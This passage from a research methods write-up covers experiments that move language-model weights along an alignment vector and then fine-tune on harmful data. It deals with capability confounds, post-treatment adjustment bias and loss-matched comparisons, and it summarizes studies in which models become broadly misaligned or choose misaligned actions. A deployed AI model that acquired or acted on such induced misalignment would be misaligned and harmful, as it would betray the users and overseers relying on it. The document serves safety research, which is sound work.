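Software for paired tests already exists. Kübler and colleagues provide a script that works with EleutherAI's test software, though it tests for a drop in accuracy, not for equivalence. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library that handles paired questions, groups and corrections for multiple tests. To run a paired test with either, researchers need to save the score on each question, not just the averages.

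## What to do when capability moves along the path

If capability changes along the path, the researcher can change the path, add a control with the same capability change, or correct for the change statistically. It is best to try these in that order, because a correction made after the experiment needs the most assumptions.

### Changing the path

The easiest remedy is to keep only a range of λ in which capability passes the equivalence test. This usually narrows the range of alignment too. On the Qwen2.5-7B path described earlier, the ToxiGen score did not change where the multiple-choice scores were nearly constant. Even if alignment changes linearly with λ, halving the range halves the effect, so detecting it takes about four times as many fine-tuning runs.

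A study with several training seeds or model families should use the same range of λ for all of them. Dropping only the runs that failed the capability test can bias the comparison, because alignment training affects which runs fail.

Different endpoints may give a wide range of alignment with less change in capability. Besides the SFT and DPO pairs recommended earlier, researchers could use models whose alignment differs because of their pretraining data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) made synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems about 1% of the training text of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The base model then chose the misaligned of two actions in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 45% without the documents. On scenarios the documents did not cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Average performance on seven capability benchmarks fell by at most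 4 points, which is still too much for a two-point margin.

Two models pretrained separately would probably have a loss barrier between them. But Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the documents only in the last 10% of base-model training, and models that separate so late may well have no such barrier. However, a result for this kind of alignment may not hold for RLHF.

A separate coefficient for each layer can reduce the vector's effect where it damages capability most. *EnchTable* (2025) uses a related idea, scaling a safety vector according to how much it interferes with a model's task. With separate coefficients, however, λ no longer measures only the size of the alignment change, because two positions also differ in how that change is distributed across layers. If harmful fine-tuning mainly alters the layers with small coefficients, the result may depend on the choice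 of coefficients.

### Comparing with a control path

Suppose moving from λ = 0 to 1 lowers latent capability by 4 points and raises misalignment after harmful fine-tuning by 6 points. The researcher can make a control model that loses the same 4 points of capability without changing its alignment, then fine-tune it on the same harmful data. If it ends up 2 points more misaligned than the fine-tuned λ = 0 model, the capability loss explains about 2 of the 6 points, and the other 4 probably come from the content of the alignment vector.

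This comparison assumes that the two capability losses are alike. Random noise in the weights tends to damage many abilities at once, while alignment training might mainly affect translation. A control made by further training is usually a closer match, and it is the only practical choice when capability rises along the path. Adding a control path also doubles the number of runs. With five positions, three seeds, and both harmful and harmless fine-tuning data, each path needs 30 runs.

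### How adjustment can create an effect

Statistical adjustment looks easier, since the researcher only has to add the capability score to a regression. It can produce an effect that does not exist. Let susceptibility S, the misalignment that follows harmful fine-tuning, depend on alignment A and latent capability C:

S = aA + bC

The benchmark does not measure C directly. If alignment also improves answer format, the measured score is:

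M = C + kA

Substituting C = M − kA gives:

S = (a − bk)A + bM

A regression of S on A and M therefore estimates a − bk as the effect of alignment, when the true effect is a. With a = 0, b = 0.3 and k = 1, alignment seems to reduce susceptibility by 0.3 per unit although it has no effect at all. Three models show how this happens:

| Model | Alignment | Latent capability | Measured score | Susceptibility |
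|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 50 | 50 | 15 |
| Y | 10 | 50 | 60 | 15 |
| Z | 10 | 40 | 50 | 12 |

X and Y have the same latent capability and the same susceptibility. Adjusting for the measured score compares X with Z instead. Z has the same score as X because its better answer format hides its lower capability, and that lower capability is the only reason it is less susceptible.

Leaving out the adjustment can also bias the estimate, but sometimes by less. If alignment changes latent capability by c points per unit, a regression on A alone estimates a + bc. Its error is bc, while the error after adjustment is −bk, so adjustment increases the error whenever more of the change in score comes from format than from ability. If 82% of a measured gain came from format, as in Lyu's study of reinforcement learning, the adjusted estimate would have more than four times the error of the unadjusted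 one.

A single path also makes it hard to separate the effects of A and M on S, because A and M both follow λ. Suppose A rises from 0 to 10, M rises from 50 to 60, and S rises by 3, all evenly. Effects of 0.3 per unit of A and 0 per unit of M fit these data perfectly, but so do effects of 0 and 0.3, or −0.3 and 0.6. If the curve for A or M bends, a regression can separate the effects, but only by relying on the exact shape of the bend.

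To separate A from M, the researcher needs several paths on which they change in different proportions, which can come from other training seeds or model sizes. Each model family should have its own intercept in the regression, since families may differ in susceptibility for unrelated reasons. Eleven positions on one path come from only two trained models, so adding paths helps more than adding positions.

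More paths do not remove the error −bk, however. They only make the estimate of a − bk more precise. To reduce the error itself, the researcher has to replace M with a measure that format hardly affects, such as the score after an identical short fine-tune, or report the result for a range of k:

a = (coefficient of A) + k × (coefficient of M)

With coefficients of −0.3 and 0.3, the estimated effect of alignment is −0.3 if k is 0, −0.15 if k is 0.5, and 0 if k is 1. Unless a study can rule out k = 1, it does not show that alignment reduces susceptibility.

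### The same mistake in other experiments

Statisticians call M a post-treatment variable because the treatment (here, alignment) affects it. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, found that researchers had controlled for such variables or used them to select cases in 35 of 75 experiments in leading political science journals. The resulting bias can be of any size and in either direction.

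They demonstrate it with their own experiment on 1,234 people. All participants read about a state judge, and a randomly chosen group also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. The participants then rated how likely they were to vote to keep her in office on a four-point scale, and afterwards placed her on a scale from liberal to conservative.

| Analysis | Estimated effect of the endorsement |
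|---|---|
| No adjustment | −0.214 |
| Controlling for ideological distance from the judge | −0.057 |
| Only people who felt close to her | +0.257 |
| Only people who felt further away | −0.460 |

Only the first estimate is unbiased. The endorsement made the judge seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after reading about it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without reading about it. Comparisons of models with equal benchmark scores can be biased in the same way, as with X and Z.

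Montgomery and colleagues recommend controlling only for variables that the treatment cannot affect, preferably ones measured beforehand. When alignment is the treatment, these include the model's size, its pretraining data and the base model's benchmark score. These are constant along a single path, so controlling for them helps only in comparisons between families. Montgomery and colleagues also warn that finding no significant difference in a variable does not make it safe to control for. An equivalence test is more useful here because it can limit how much capability could explain. If latent capability differs by less than δ and the simple equation for S holds, capability can explain a difference in susceptibility of at most |b|δ.

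The unadjusted difference in misalignment between two positions is still the total effect of moving the weights, including any effect through capability, because the researcher sets λ. This difference may be more useful than the adjusted one to a developer who wants to know which released model is safer to fine-tune.

Discarding incoherent answers before calculating a misalignment rate also selects on a post-treatment variable, because the starting model can affect how many answers are incoherent. The bounds used earlier for unreadable benchmark answers work here too. If a researcher discards 20% of the answers and 10% of the rest are misaligned, the rate among all answers lies between 8% and 28%.

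### Fine-tuning from altered starting points

No published experiment appears to take models from several positions on one weight path, fine-tune each on the same narrow harmful data, and compare the resulting misalignment, though some experiments share part of this design.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) varies the starting point by changing the amount of training instead of mixing weights. The researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones, for tasks that included writing positive film reviews and holding safe conversations. Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster after a little negative training, and then the decline slowed. The ranking of two starting points can therefore depend on how long the harmful fine-tuning lasts. More positive examples also give a model more practice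 at the task, so this design does not separate alignment from capability either.

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to a vector-edited start. They trained a LoRA adapter to produce an unwanted trait, attached it to the model and froze it. They then trained a second adapter on data showing both the unwanted trait and a wanted one, removed the first adapter and tested the model. In one case, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The wanted trait was speaking French and the unwanted one was emergent misalignment.

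The model learned less misalignment when it already had a misaligned adapter attached, probably because there was less left to learn. Averaged over nine setups, this method strongly suppressed unwanted traits, though the confidence intervals were wide. It also retained less of the wanted trait than some other methods. The replies were about as coherent as those of a model trained on clean data, or more so, so incoherence did not cause the low misalignment scores.

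This experiment used two control adapters. A random one of the same size had almost no effect. One trained on an unrelated trait reduced the unwanted trait in several setups, though by less than the matching adapter did. With only the random control, the matching adapter's whole effect would have seemed specific to the unwanted trait, when part of it comes from attaching any trained adapter. This is a good reason to include a trained control path as well as a random one.

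However, Riché and colleagues remove the altered weights before testing, while a path experiment keeps them. A less aligned starting model might learn less misalignment and still end up more misaligned, because it keeps the misalignment it started with. So their result does not predict which position on a path would produce the most misaligned model.

*Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a similar method, with "security vectors" trained on 100 harmful examples and active during fine-tuning. The paper includes a capability check that path experiments could copy. Models fine-tuned with the vectors learned a new question-answering task just as well as models fine-tuned without them, so the vectors had not blocked learning in general.

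*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) fine-tunes models with edited weights on ordinary fine-tuning data. The edits stayed in the weights even in runs where the behaviour they had caused disappeared. A path experiment therefore has to measure alignment again after fine-tuning.

### Matching the later fine-tuning

Mixed models may also learn the harmful data at different speeds. If the model at one position on the path learns more slowly, it will look resistant to misalignment when it has only learned less. This can happen even if the models start with equal benchmark scores. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found that some base models that performed worse than others after pretraining performed better after fine-tuning.

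How misaligned a model becomes depends heavily on how much it learns from the harmful training data. In most runs by Zhang and colleagues, misalignment increased as the loss on that data fell. When they tried different learning-rate schedules on one model and dataset, no schedule gave much better alignment at a similar or lower loss. For GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate to 3% of its usual value, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the training task.

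Their checkpoints also show how much the stopping point can matter. In one pair of runs with 40 training steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no significant misalignment up to step 8, and its base model showed none up to step 36. Each had learned at least 98% of the insecure-code task by that point. A researcher who stopped both runs at step 20 might have concluded that only the aligned model was susceptible, although both were misaligned by the end.

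The base model's scores seem to have been noisier, which could explain part of the delay. In its other run, a gap of 1.34 points was not significant, while a smaller gap of 1.02 points was highly significant for Qwen3-235B. Still, success on the narrow task is a poor basis for matching, because it can level off before misalignment appears.

Researchers should save checkpoints at the same steps for every λ and measure each checkpoint's loss on held-out harmful replies. They can then plot misalignment twice, once against the number of steps and once against the loss. If the curves for two values of λ differ when plotted against steps but coincide when plotted against loss, learning speed is enough to explain the difference.

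Matching models on loss can bias the comparison, because the starting model affects the loss. If one model starts at a loss of 1.2 and another at 0.9, and the researcher stops training both at 0.6, the first model's loss has fallen twice as far. Differences like this are likely when the starting models differ in alignment. In the experiments by Riché and colleagues, attaching the unwanted trait lowered the initial loss on the training task. A report should therefore give the initial loss and the full loss curve, and use the comparison at equal loss to check the comparison at equal steps.

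*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) evaluates defences on four criteria that also suit path experiments. The criteria are whether a defence prevents broad misalignment, still allows the model to learn the narrow harmful behaviour, allows it to learn harmless tasks well, and keeps its answers coherent. A position on the path that scores well only on the first criterion has probably lost some ability to learn.

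### From pattern to conclusion

In this table, "latent capability" means the measure chosen in advance as least sensitive to format, and "misalignment" means misalignment after harmful fine-tuning, compared with a harmless control.

| Observed pattern | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Alignment changes by less than m | None about alignment, whatever happens to capability |
| Latent capability passes the equivalence test; misalignment changes at equal steps and at equal loss | Moving along this vector changes susceptibility, and a capability difference within the margin is unlikely to explain it |
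| The same, and a benign fine-tuning path shows no such change | The alignment content of the vector probably causes the change |
| Written scores move; latent capability passes | As in the two rows above, without adjusting for the written scores |
| The equivalence test is undecided | Capability may have changed; report the largest difference the data allow and how much misalignment it could explain |
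| Latent capability passes only in part of the range | A conclusion for that part only, if alignment still changes by m there and new questions confirm the result |
| Latent capability moves; there is no suitable control | The total effect of moving the weights, with no separate effect of alignment |
| Latent capability moves; a control with the same capability change shows the same change in misalignment | No evidence of a separate effect of alignment |
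| Latent capability moves; the control shows a clearly smaller change in misalignment | Alignment content probably explains the difference, if the two capability changes are alike |
| Several paths give the same sign for a over every plausible k | A tentative effect of alignment, reported as a range |
| Misalignment differs at equal steps but not at equal loss | Learning speed may explain the difference |
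| Many answers are incoherent at some positions | Only what holds at both ends of the bounds |
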